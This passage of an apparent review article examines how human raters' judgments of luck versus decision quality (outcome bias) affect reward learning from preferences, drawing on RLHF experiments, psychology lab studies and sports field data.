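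Ten people answered each of three questions, and each person compared 50 pairs. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To steer people towards judging by regret, the researchers asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" To steer them towards judging by the change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to both the rewards in the segment and the van's final position. The researchers replaced anyone who failed the quiz or preferred a segment that ended in failure to one that did not.

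The table gives the share of answers that matched those of a noiseless rater using each score. For each steered group, the paper reports agreement only with the score that group's question was meant to encourage.

| Question | Agreement with change in expected return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | 69.4% | – |
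| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | – | 61.2% |

With the neutral question, the two scores did almost equally well, differing by 1.9 points, or about ten answers out of 500. But the scores can disagree only if at least one of the vans enters a tunnel, which may have been uncommon. In the companion experiment without tunnels, most segments consisted of random moves. On a 10 × 10 grid with four tunnels, a van making three random moves enters a tunnel about one time in eight. If the researchers built their pairs the same way, at least three-quarters of the pairs involved no luck.

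How much the ten-answer difference means depends on how often the scores disagreed, which the paper does not report. The overall percentages are consistent with disagreement on 100 pairs or on only 20. Leaving ties aside, with 100 pairs people would have sided with the change in expected return 55 times and with regret 45 times, which could easily be chance. With 20 pairs, the split would have been 15 to 5, a clear lean towards outcomes.

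Agreement with regret was 4.7 points lower when people were asked about decision-making than when they were asked the neutral question, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 500 answers in each group, it would have to reach about six points to be significant, even if every answer came from a different person. The likelihood of the data under the regret model rose slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.41). The two measures can move in opposite directions because likelihood gives more weight to answers that contradict a large difference in regret. People may also have tried to judge the decision and got it wrong, since whether a tunnel is worth entering depends on the average value of its exits, which the interface did not display.

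The only significant effect was unintended. Answers to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" were more likely under the regret model than answers to the neutral question were. They were hardly more likely under the change in expected return (p = 0.88), the score the question was meant to encourage. The main text reports the unintended effect as p < 0.05 and an appendix reports it as p < 0.01. These are compatible, but the paper does not give the exact p-value.

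The wording may explain part of this result, because "prefer to start with" can sound like a question about which opening move to choose, which would direct attention to the decision. But the group may also have understood the game better or answered more carefully. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a way to check this when discussing their deterministic experiments. They argue that if an intervention had only taught people the rewards better, that group's answers would have the lowest loss under every model. They found no such pattern in those experiments, but in the tunnel grid the answers to "prefer to start with" had the lowest loss under both regret and the change in expected return. The significance test also treats the answers as independent, although only ten people gave them, so one or two unusually careful people could have had a large effect.

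The researchers also learned rewards from each group's answers. With the change-in-expected-return model, answers to the "prefer to start with" question led to near-optimal driving more often than answers to the neutral question. With the regret model, answers to the question about decision-making did better than answers to the neutral question in larger datasets, but the same or worse in smaller ones. These comparisons come from reading the performance curves, not from significance tests. The learned reward could also improve because people answered more carefully, regardless of how they judge luck.

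### Steering raters when nothing is random

The same researchers had much clearer success in deterministic grids. In one experiment, they showed people each segment's partial return or regret but did not tell them to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these scores, gave them practice pairs with feedback, and then asked which path scored higher. A third experiment used the same training but collected the comparisons in a new spaceship game with different rewards. A fourth changed only the wording of the question.

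Each cell in the table gives the agreement in the control group, then in the group that the researchers steered towards that score.

| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
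| Question only | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four increases in agreement with partial return were significant, but only the first two increases for regret were. The control figures in the top row are low partly because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two scores disagree. The control group's data, 1,793 preferences from 50 people over two rounds, are so similar to the 2022 dataset that they may be largely the same answers. If so, they should not count as a second, independent finding in favour of regret.

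In the question-only experiment, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return by about ten points. The question about decision-making made no difference, as in the tunnel grid. Its lack of effect in the deterministic grid could be because people who were asked which path they preferred already agreed with regret about 70% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

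People also found the regret rule more reasonable. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who had learned it gave it an average of 6.3, against 4.2 for partial return. After they moved to the spaceship game, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. But people with regret training rated their ability to work out the score in that game lower, at 4.6 out of 7 against 6.0, and found it harder to stay focused. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game had tired them. The researchers suggest that training people to recognise good decisions intuitively might work better than teaching them the calculation.

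Steering usually improved the learned rewards as well, including in the spaceship game, where regret training had not increased agreement with regret. Training in partial return was the exception. Its random segments included too few pairs in which one van reached the destination early, so the data contained little information about the penalty for an extra move. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind made near-optimal driving more common.

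These experiments show that a developer can change what raters respond to, but the regret training would not teach them to ignore luck. That training taught people to compare the "biggest possible final score", meaning the money collected so far plus the most that the van could still earn. In a deterministic grid, this score ranks segments from the same starting point exactly as regret does. In the tunnel grid, a van that came out next to the destination by luck would get full credit for it. People who applied the training there would judge by the change in expected return rather than by regret. To teach them to judge the decision, the researchers would have had to either explain how to average over the exits or end the clip at the tunnel entrance, before the result was visible.

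### Does the exclusion rule remove people who judge decisions?

Both research teams excluded anyone who ever preferred a segment ending in failure to one that did not, taking this as a sign of inattention or of not understanding the game. In the 2022 study, this rule excluded 35 of the 85 people who had passed the quiz. In the question-only experiment, the quiz and this rule together excluded 33 of 60 people, including 13 of the 22 who answered the question about decision-making. The researchers stopped at nine people per group because they could not find a tenth for that question without risking a change in the pool of available subjects. The paper gives no such counts for the tunnel grid.

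In a deterministic grid, the rule should treat people who judge the decision and people who judge the outcome alike. A van that could have earned 40 points from its current position ends up 90 points worse off if it drives into a sheep, but only a few points worse off if it takes a few wrong turns. Both kinds of rater should therefore reject the collision.

In a stochastic environment, a good decision can end in failure. In the safe-or-risky task with r_win = 11, for example, gambling is the better choice, and a noisy rater who judges by regret prefers a losing gamble to the safe action 62% of the time. If the researchers count the loss as a failure and show five such pairs, the rule excludes more than 99% of these raters. It keeps almost all noisy raters who judge by partial return, because they prefer the losing gamble about once in 22,000 comparisons. The remaining data would then suggest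 that everyone judges by outcomes.

The tunnel experiment raises the question of whether any of its tunnels could send a van into a sheep. One of the paper's illustrations shows a sheep at a tunnel exit. Suppose two vans enter that tunnel. The first comes out on the sheep, and the second comes out near the destination but then turns the wrong way. The first van did better by regret because it made one fewer mistake, but the researchers would have removed the answers of any participant who said so.

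The map used for the comparisons probably had no such exit. With four tunnels, a van entering one has three possible exits. If one exit is worth −50 and the other two at most 50 each, entering is worth at most about 17 on average. A van driving on ordinary road from the farthest corner of a 10 × 10 grid can earn about 33, so entering the leftmost tunnels would not have been the best move. The rule therefore probably did not remove people who judged decisions in this experiment. The same rule would be a serious problem in an experiment where sensible risks sometimes end very badly.

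### Judging the agent against its usual behaviour

Regret compares a decision with the best one available, but trainers may compare it with what the agent normally does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. People rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

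The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour to avoid them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so people in all three groups rated the same first step.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
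| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The detour earned praise from people who had seen the dog do worse and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback as the advantage under the agent's current policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π and V^π are expected returns like Q* and V*, but they assume the agent continues with its current policy. The data only partly fit this formula. A dog that repeats its usual step has an advantage of zero, yet people punished the "alright" dog for doing so. Its mean rating was even lower than the "good" dog's, although the difference was not significant. People seem to have considered both the dog's habits and the route they wanted it to take.

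The dog's moves involved no chance, so this experiment does not show how people respond to luck either. But COACH, the learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues based on it, can tolerate luck in the ratings. COACH adjusts the policy in proportion to the trainer's feedback. To improve the policy, the feedback only has to equal the advantage on average, apart from an amount that does not depend on the action. So a trainer could rate each step by r + V^π(s′) − V^π(s), which is the advantage plus luck, and the luck would average out. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH that also credits earlier actions converges when the feedback equals the advantage exactly.

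Numerical ratings avoid the problem with comparisons only if people's ratings are proportional to the gains and losses. In the earlier gamble, which wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise, a trainer might rate each win 20 and each loss −50, the lowest rating available. The average rating is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13, so the agent would learn to take a gamble that loses 9.1 on average.

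People's comparisons also depend on what they expect of the agent. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a poor driver may go over the edge, perhaps after the clip has ended. Their model replaces the optimal advantage in the regret formula with the advantage under the policy that the rater believes the agent will follow. In an experiment, they primed human raters to change their beliefs about the agent's abilities, and the raters' preferences changed significantly.

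Such beliefs can make a deterministic task look like a gamble. In another example from Dandekar and colleagues, a risky action leads to a state where the agent itself chooses between a winning move and a losing one. The environment involves no chance, but the rater cannot control that later choice. If the agent picks the losing move more than half the time, the safe action is better. The researchers argue that raters should assume perfect play if they can give unlimited noiseless comparisons and the agent can learn any policy, but should usually account for the agent's weaknesses if data is limited or the agent is less capable. In simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse policies.

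If a rater chooses the inland road because they distrust the driver, an algorithm that assumes regret would wrongly infer that the cliff road is a poor choice even for a perfect driver, perhaps because accidents carry a large penalty or the journey time hardly matters. The same distrust could lower raters' agreement with both scores in the tunnel grid, since both use V* and so assume that the van drives perfectly from whichever exit it reaches. A rater who expects the van to get lost would give a distant exit a lower value than either score assigns, whether they were judging the decision to enter or the result.

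## Laboratory experiments on outcome bias

Psychologists began asking whether people judge decisions or outcomes long before reward-learning researchers did, and their experiments gave clearer evidence than the random tunnels did. To demonstrate outcome bias, an experimenter has to tell people everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, and then vary only the outcome.

### Doctors and gamblers

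Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for outcome bias with written cases in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In one case, a 55-year-old man has to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

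Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with instructions to judge the quality of the thinking. Each student saw both the success and failure versions of a case, placed far apart in the list. Ratings of the physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death. Across seven such pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a good outcome. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, rated the success higher in 44% and rated the failure higher in 9%.

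The researchers asked the last eight students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no but still rated the successes significantly higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had favoured the successes on average.

Because that sample had only seven people, a later experiment tested the same point with 29. It included only people who said that outcomes should not affect ratings of a decision. The instructions also ruled out two sensible reasons for blaming the physician by stating that somebody else performed the surgery and that the physician knew nothing the reader didn't. A good outcome still raised ratings of the decision by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. The effect was small, but people also expected the lucky physicians to be more competent in future, by 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

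In medical cases, it can be unclear what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his choice on the scale from −30 to 30.

| His choice | The wheel | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He wins $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He wins nothing | −6.5 |
| $200 for certain | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
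| $200 for certain | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

Across four sets of choices like this one, winning added 9.9 points to the rating of a gamble. When the man played safe, his choice was rated 5.0 points higher if the wheel showed that the gamble would have lost, although he received the same money either way.

None of the scores discussed so far predicts this second effect, because partial return, regret and the change in expected return all give the safe choice the same value regardless of the wheel's outcome. In a comparison of segments, the other clip could remind raters of what might have happened, so that a safe action looks like a missed chance beside a winning gamble and a narrow escape beside a losing one. If raters react this way, luck affects their view of both clips, and a model that scores each clip separately will wrongly attribute part of the effect to a difference in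 reward.

### A replication with 692 people

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, with preregistered hypotheses and exclusion rules. Each person read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. The next table compares their results with the original results for this case on the same scale.

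| Who decided | Who rated | After success | After failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | The same 20 people rated both | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | Separate groups | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | The same 20 people rated both | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | Separate groups | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The differences in the replication are 1.10 standard deviations of the ratings for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about the physician's success would, about 78% of the time, give a higher rating than one who read about the failure.

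Aiyer and colleagues then asked all participants whether outcomes should count. Only 44 said outcomes probably or definitely should not. They still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. The original finding therefore holds up, although with so few people the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 standard deviations.

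More surprisingly, most people thought that outcomes *should* count, with the four groups averaging between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Baron and Hershey's students had mostly said the opposite. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, since people answered this one just after giving a rating that they might want to justify. But if the answers are sincere, most raters who favour lucky decisions are applying a standard that they would defend, and reminding them to be careful won't change it. A developer who wants raters to judge the decision itself has to explain why they should ignore the outcome. In the tunnel experiment, merely asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect.

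Neither study shows whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them, because everyone learned how the operation ended. Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019), in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, added a version with no outcome. They asked 46 parents to rate decisions by other parents who had gone against official advice, for example on vaccination or a child's sport. In some cases a good outcome changed the ratings more than a bad one did, and for one decision a bad outcome made no significant difference. A developer would therefore need to correct for raters who are too generous about good luck as well as those who are too harsh about bad luck.

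### Seeing one outcome or both

The differences in the table above are larger when separate groups rate the two outcomes. Many of Baron and Hershey's students said that they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, whatever the new outcome. People who see the same decision end both well and badly can also notice that only luck has changed, a comparison that isn't available to people who see one outcome. The two studies also differed in other ways, such as whether they recruited students or online workers, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

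The parents' ratings suggest that memory matters more than whether the same person rates both outcomes. Each parent rated both outcomes of a decision a week apart, and ratings averaged 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale when the outcome was good. Relative to its variation between people, this difference was 1.69, compared with 0.90 for the original medical cases. However, Damnjanović and colleagues chose their cases based on effect sizes in a pilot study, which probably makes the 1.69 larger than it would be for decisions in general.

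A rater comparing two clips side by side usually sees different decisions, each with one outcome. If both clips show the same gamble, once won and once lost, the rater can see that they differ only by luck and call it a tie. But if one clip shows a winning gamble and the other shows the safe action, neither clip shows how else the gamble could have ended.

In a task with many states, a random pair rarely shows the same decision twice. When one does, the algorithm learns nothing from it about whether to gamble if its reward depends only on the state and the action. Raters can therefore best correct for luck in comparisons that don't affect the agent's choice. A developer who can rerun the environment could show raters both outcomes of the gamble beside the safe action. Drawing raters' attention to the decision first may also help. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Sezer and colleagues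 in which emphasizing people's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias.

*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) used a design closer to ordinary segment comparisons. Each decision appeared only once, and poor decisions ended well while sensible ones ended badly. In one case, a student goes to an all-night party two days before an important exam and passes. In another, a student stuck in traffic gets out and walks as fast as he can, but arrives too late to sit his exam. A person who judged only the decisions would rate the sensible ones higher.

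On average, people did the reverse. On a six-point scale, the lucky mistakes scored 0.11 points higher in a test with 10 cases and 0.77 points higher in a test with 24. The two tests used different people and partly different cases, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the details. But the choice between regret and the change in expected return depends on the direction of the effect, because the two scores disagree in these cases.

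Individuals varied widely around these averages. In the longer test, their scores ranged from 1.5 points in favour of the sensible decisions to 4.2 points in favour of the lucky ones. The two halves of the test agreed well (a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect), so these differences are not just noise. A pool of raters is therefore likely to contain some who judge mostly by outcomes and some who judge mostly by decisions, and this mixture can make a bad gamble look good. A developer could use a test like Berthet's to choose raters, but a general test of reasoning would be a poor substitute, because the correlations between outcome bias and seven other biases were all 0.22 or lower.

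### Paying for luck

Readers of written cases have nothing at stake, and people might behave differently if their answers affected somebody's pay. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, tested this with pairs of students. One student, the agent, chose between a lottery and a certain payment on behalf of the other, the principal. An experimenter then threw a four-sided die in front of everyone, so the principal learned what the lottery would have paid even if the agent had refused it. The principal could then divide up to $15 of the experimenters' money however they liked between the agent and a randomly chosen third person.

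The 114 principals each did this ten times with different agents. If the agent had chosen the lottery, a win raised the agent's payment by $4.42, after adjustment for the amount the principal received and the quality of the choice. If the agent had chosen the certain payment, principals gave the agent $1.67 more when the lottery would have lost, even though the die could not have changed what the principal received. Principals gave the third person more when the agent's choice turned out to be the worse one, so they were not simply taking out a bad mood on everyone.

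In further sessions, principals had to pay for what they gave. The effects shrank to about $2.51 and $0.79 when each dollar given cost them a dollar, and to $1.72 and $1.07 when it cost them 33 cents.

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, studied punishment. A principal wins $6 if a die shows one of the principal's winning numbers. The principal starts with one winning number, and the agent can buy up to four more at 50 cents each. After seeing how many the agent bought, the principal can reduce the agent's earnings by up to $4, at a cost of 25 cents per dollar. The number bought fully reveals the agent's effort, so the roll adds no information about it.

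When principals saw the roll first, a win reduced the punishment by $0.67. Each extra number the agent had bought reduced it by $0.36, so a win had nearly the same effect as two extra numbers, or 1.4 standard deviations of effort. Principals who had to decide before seeing the roll reduced the punishment by $0.57 for each number bought, a 58% stronger response, although the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Luck may therefore draw attention away from the agent's decision, in addition to affecting the punishment directly.

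Hiding the roll corresponds to ending a clip before the result appears. Raters can't be relied on to avoid seeing the result on their own. When principals could choose whether to see the roll before deciding on a punishment, about 90% looked if it was free, and 30% looked even if it cost 25 cents. The agents better understood that seeing the roll could bias the principal. When they controlled whether the principal saw it, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses.

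People who rate segments usually have no stake in what happens in the clip, so Brownback and Kuhn's experiment with third parties is the closest match. They asked 99 online workers to punish agents at a small cost to themselves. A win for the principal reduced these punishments by $0.28, and each number the agent bought reduced them by $0.20. Another group saw one round and earned a bonus for guessing how many numbers the agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. They guessed higher for lucky agents, even when the effort they had seen was the same. Neither group had a stake in the roll, so disappointment cannot explain either result.

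Raters may favor a lucky outcome over compliance with their own instructions. In *Good decision vs. good results*, an experiment on financial agents, some principals first told the agent how much to invest. They were more satisfied with an agent who ignored the request and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost.

### How much weight luck receives

These amounts make it possible to compare luck with the quality of the decision in the same units. Suppose a person's judgment follows

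score = −regret + w × the sum of the luck terms

With w = 0 this is the regret model, and with w = 1 it is the change in expected return.

In Gurdal and colleagues' experiment, an extra dollar of expected value from the agent's choice added 49 cents to the payment. For a $20 lottery, a win added the $4.42 already mentioned, plus about $3.90 because the principal had received more money, for a total of about 41 cents per dollar of luck. In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, each number bought was worth an average of a dollar to the principal, and the difference between winning and losing was $6.

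| Who judged | Effect of a dollar of expected value | Effect of a dollar of luck | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals who rewarded, $20 lottery | 49 cents | 41 cents | 0.85 |
| Principals who punished | 36 cents | 11 cents | 0.31 |
| Third parties who punished | 20 cents | 5 cents | 0.23 |

These figures are rough. In the first row, w would be about 1.3 for a $10 lottery and 0.7 for a $30 one, so people do not weigh luck strictly in proportion to its size. In the other rows, buying numbers cost the agent money, and people may have rewarded the sacrifice as well as the benefit, which would make luck look less important. Still, all three values lie between the two models, and none is close to zero.

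A partial weight on luck would prevent some of the errors described earlier. In the gamble worth −9.1, a win of 1 has a luck term of 10.1. If w is the weight on luck, a noiseless rater prefers a winning gamble to a safe 0 only when w × 10.1 is more than 9.1, so w must be above 0.90. At w = 0.3, the rater would prefer the safe 0 even after watching the gamble win, and the agent would correctly learn to play safe.

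When a decision is close, however, even a small w can reverse the rater's preference. In the safe-or-risky task with r_win = 11, gambling is better by only 0.5, but a loss has a luck term of −10.5, so any w above 0.05 makes a noiseless rater prefer the safe action to a losing gamble. If r_win is 9, a slightly higher w is enough to make the rater prefer a winning gamble to the safe action, although the safe action is now better. The labels are then the same in both cases, as they are for a rater who judges by partial return. The counterexample about identifiability therefore also applies to people who judge mainly by the decision, as long as luck has some influence on them.

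Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, designed an experiment on a further danger, that rewarding luck encourages bad choices. Principals see what both of two lotteries paid and then decide whether to give the agent a bonus. Loewenfeld's model predicts that they can end up rewarding the worse lottery if it usually pays more than the other. A single die shows how this can happen:

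| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A pays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Lottery B pays | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Lottery A offers the same prizes as lottery B, except that a 7 replaces a 6, so anyone who prefers more money should choose A. But when a single roll decides both lotteries, B pays more on five rolls out of six, and a principal who rewards the better result would usually reward an agent for choosing B. With a separate roll for each lottery, A would win slightly more often than B. Giving two segments the same luck can make comparisons less noisy, but it can also reverse the majority preference.

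### When outcomes are evidence

Judging by outcomes is often reasonable. When a bridge collapses, investigators are usually right to suspect the engineers first. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) asked when such judgments are justified. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, wrote that they criticised other research for failing to establish that the judgments were biased. He replied that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias.

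Baron and Hershey's original paper described two ways in which an outcome can be informative. The decision-maker may have known something the judge does not, in which case a bad result suggests that the risk was visible beforehand. The judge can also learn about the odds from an outcome, which helps with similar decisions in future. Neither applies if the judge already knows the odds and everything else the decision-maker knew. *Hindsight Evidence* applies the first idea to law, arguing that courts have not systematically treated outcomes as possible evidence of a decision's quality.

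The safe-or-risky task with r_win = 11 shows the difference. Suppose a rater believes the chance of winning is either 70% or 30%, with equal probability, and that the agent knew which. At 70% the gamble is worth 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.7, and at 30% it is worth −3.7. Before seeing the result, the rater values the gamble at the average, 0.5.

If the gamble wins, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the favourable odds to

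(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

and the rater should now value the decision at 0.7 × 4.7 − 0.3 × 3.7 = 2.2. If it loses, the probability falls to 0.3 and the value to −1.2. This rater has good reason to prefer the winning gamble to the safe action and the safe action to the losing gamble. A rater who knows that the chance is exactly 50% should value the gamble at 0.5 whether it won or lost.

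If the agent did not know the odds either, the result is no evidence of how well it reasoned. But regret depends on the true odds, not on what the agent believed, so a rater estimating regret should still take the result into account. Therefore, even when a rater's labels follow outcomes, an experimenter cannot conclude that the rater is biased without also knowing what the rater knew.

Knowledge of the odds could help distinguish inference from bias, because someone drawing a sensible inference should rely less on each new outcome as they learn the odds. After 12 wins and 8 losses, the rater in the example would be about 97% sure of the favourable odds, and another loss would lower their estimate of the gamble's value only from 4.4 to 4.1. In the experiments with money, luck still affected people even though they knew the odds from the start, and the effect persisted when Gurdal and colleagues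 extended the experiment to 25 rounds.

A sensible inference also accounts for the stakes. Suppose a rater knows that a gamble either wins 1 or loses 100, and considers every chance of winning equally likely. After one win, the estimated chance of winning is two-thirds, which makes the gamble worth about −33. This rater would need to see 100 wins in a row before preferring the gamble to a safe 0, while a rater who just favours the better result would prefer it after one win.

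Baron and Hershey tested what people do when inference and outcome bias favor opposite answers. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the next card was red. One deck was ordinary, with half its cards red, and the other was a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. If every share was equally likely initially, a red card from the mystery deck raised its estimated share of red cards to two-thirds, so switching after a win was a mistake. A black card lowered the estimate to one-third, so switching was right.

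Each student learned that the classmate had won both times or lost both times, then said whether they would let the classmate choose again. Among those who read about the wins, 13 became more willing and 1 less willing. Among those who read about the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing, although the losing classmate had made the better second choice. Some of them criticised the classmate for picking the mystery deck, which the winning classmate had also picked.

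Gurdal and colleagues offer a different defence of blaming people for bad luck. An employer who cannot see how hard people work may have to pay them by results to give them a reason to make an effort, even though this sometimes punishes someone who did everything right. They suggest that people carry this habit of judging by results into situations where it serves no purpose, such as their experiment. A rater comparing segments can see the agent's actions and has no hidden effort to encourage.

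## Field studies of professional evaluators

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students or online workers, who lost little by judging badly. A coach who mistakes luck for skill picks the wrong players and loses matches, so if expertise and high stakes removed outcome bias, coaches should be free of it. Outside the laboratory, nobody can tell an evaluator the exact odds, so researchers look for cases in which chance gave two almost identical performances different outcomes. The two performances have about the same regret and differ mainly in the luck term, so an evaluator who judges decisions should treat them alike.

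### Shots, shoot-outs and home runs

Whether a football shot that hits the goalpost goes in depends on a few centimetres. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared players who scored off the frame of the goal with players whose shots bounced out. According to their summary in The Conversation, *Skill vs luck*, 2,387 shots went in and 10,679 did not, and the researchers matched goals with misses struck from within 45 cm of the same spot. Journalists gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. Better play after the goal did not explain the difference. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked, a lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result and the player was not yet established in the team.

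The extra playing time is better evidence of bias than the ratings are. A journalist rating a player's match may reasonably count a goal, however it went in. But a coach choosing the next line-up should care about how the player is likely to perform, which the bounce does not predict. The study's main weakness is that shots matched by starting point can still differ in where they went. A ball that hits the inside of the post was slightly better aimed than one that hits the outside. This difference can explain little of the result, because a few centimetres on one shot are weak evidence of skill and the two groups of players had similar average performance.

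Penalty shoot-outs separate the outcome from the performance more cleanly. If a knockout match ends level, players take turns at penalty kicks to decide the winner, and earlier research suggests that the result is unrelated to how well the teams played during the match. Kausel, Rodríguez and Ventura (2019), in *Outcome Bias in Subjective Ratings of Performance*, found that players' ratings still reflected who won the shoot-out. One limitation is that some raters may have included the kicks in their assessment, which would be reasonable for the players who took them.

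In baseball, a long hit can clear the wall for a home run or fall just short and be caught. Yashiki (2025), in *Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak*, collected 15,703 hits that landed within 20 feet of the wall, of which 8,449 were home runs and 7,254 were outs. A player who hit a home run was about five percentage points more likely to start the next game than one who hit an out, and the effect faded but lasted at least ten games. The hits were not identical, since a home run could fly up to 40 feet farther than an out. But the two groups of players had almost the same records, with an average of 8.8 home runs each so far that season, and had been equally likely to start the previous game.

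Yashiki also tested whether more experienced managers react less to a home run. In a linear fit by age, the effect of a home run is about 11 percentage points for a manager aged 40 and 5 points for one aged 60. The evidence for years in the job is weaker. Only one of four versions of that analysis found a reduction significant at the 5% level, and when Yashiki split the managers at seven years' experience, the more experienced group reacted more strongly in the next game.

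Evaluators may reward luck more in some people than in others. Yashiki estimates that a home run near the wall helped white players about three percentage points more than others, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. *Skin Tone Penalties*, a 2026 working paper on football, compares narrow goals with narrow misses and finds that a goal raised the ratings of light-skinned players more than those of darker-skinned ones. The gap appeared in both human and algorithmic ratings, mostly in the subjective part of the rating.

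### Coaches after narrow defeats

A basketball team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as one that wins by one. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, used this to test whether coaches respond to the result itself. They used a regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump at a threshold, in this case between losing and winning. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that the data covered more than 20,000 NBA games. Teams that narrowly lost and teams that narrowly won had won nearly the same share of their previous five games, and went on to win nearly the same share of their next five, but coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

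Another summary, Brigham Young University's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, reports a larger difference. Coaches changed the line-up after a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins, an increase of about 33% rather than 17%. The 17% figure measures the jump exactly at the threshold between losing and winning, while the 33% figure probably covers a wider range of scores, in which the losing teams had played slightly worse.

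The researchers also measured one source of luck directly: the opponents' free throws, which a team can do almost nothing to stop. A team takes about 25 of these shots per game. If the opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. Skill is an unlikely explanation, because betting markets could not predict which team would shoot free throws better in a game, and a team's opponents were not consistently good or bad at them.

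Ten percentage points on 25 shots are worth only 2.5 points in the final score. If winning margins have a standard deviation of about 13 points, that is enough to turn a win into a loss in roughly 8% of evenly matched games. A loss by itself raises the chance of a change by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on which of the two summaries one uses. Multiplying these gives an expected effect of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points if coaches look only at whether they won. The actual effect, half a percentage point, falls in that range, so there is little sign that coaches allowed for the opponents' luck.

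A coach might change a line-up without thinking the old one was wrong, for example to show the owners and players that a defeat has consequences. If so, the gesture led to about one extra loss per team each season, according to the researchers' model. An earlier version of the paper, by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), studied American football, in which separate groups of players attack and defend. Coaches there revised their attacking strategy after a loss even when the defence was at fault.

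In *Replication*, Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023) found the same jump in the NBA, women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League, though it had weakened over time in some instances. Better data may be one reason it weakened. In *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, Ferguson (2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. After the losses, coaches lowered the ratings sharply and turnover among the players tripled. The bias was smaller when coaches had more complete measures of what each player had done.

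### Dismissing a head coach

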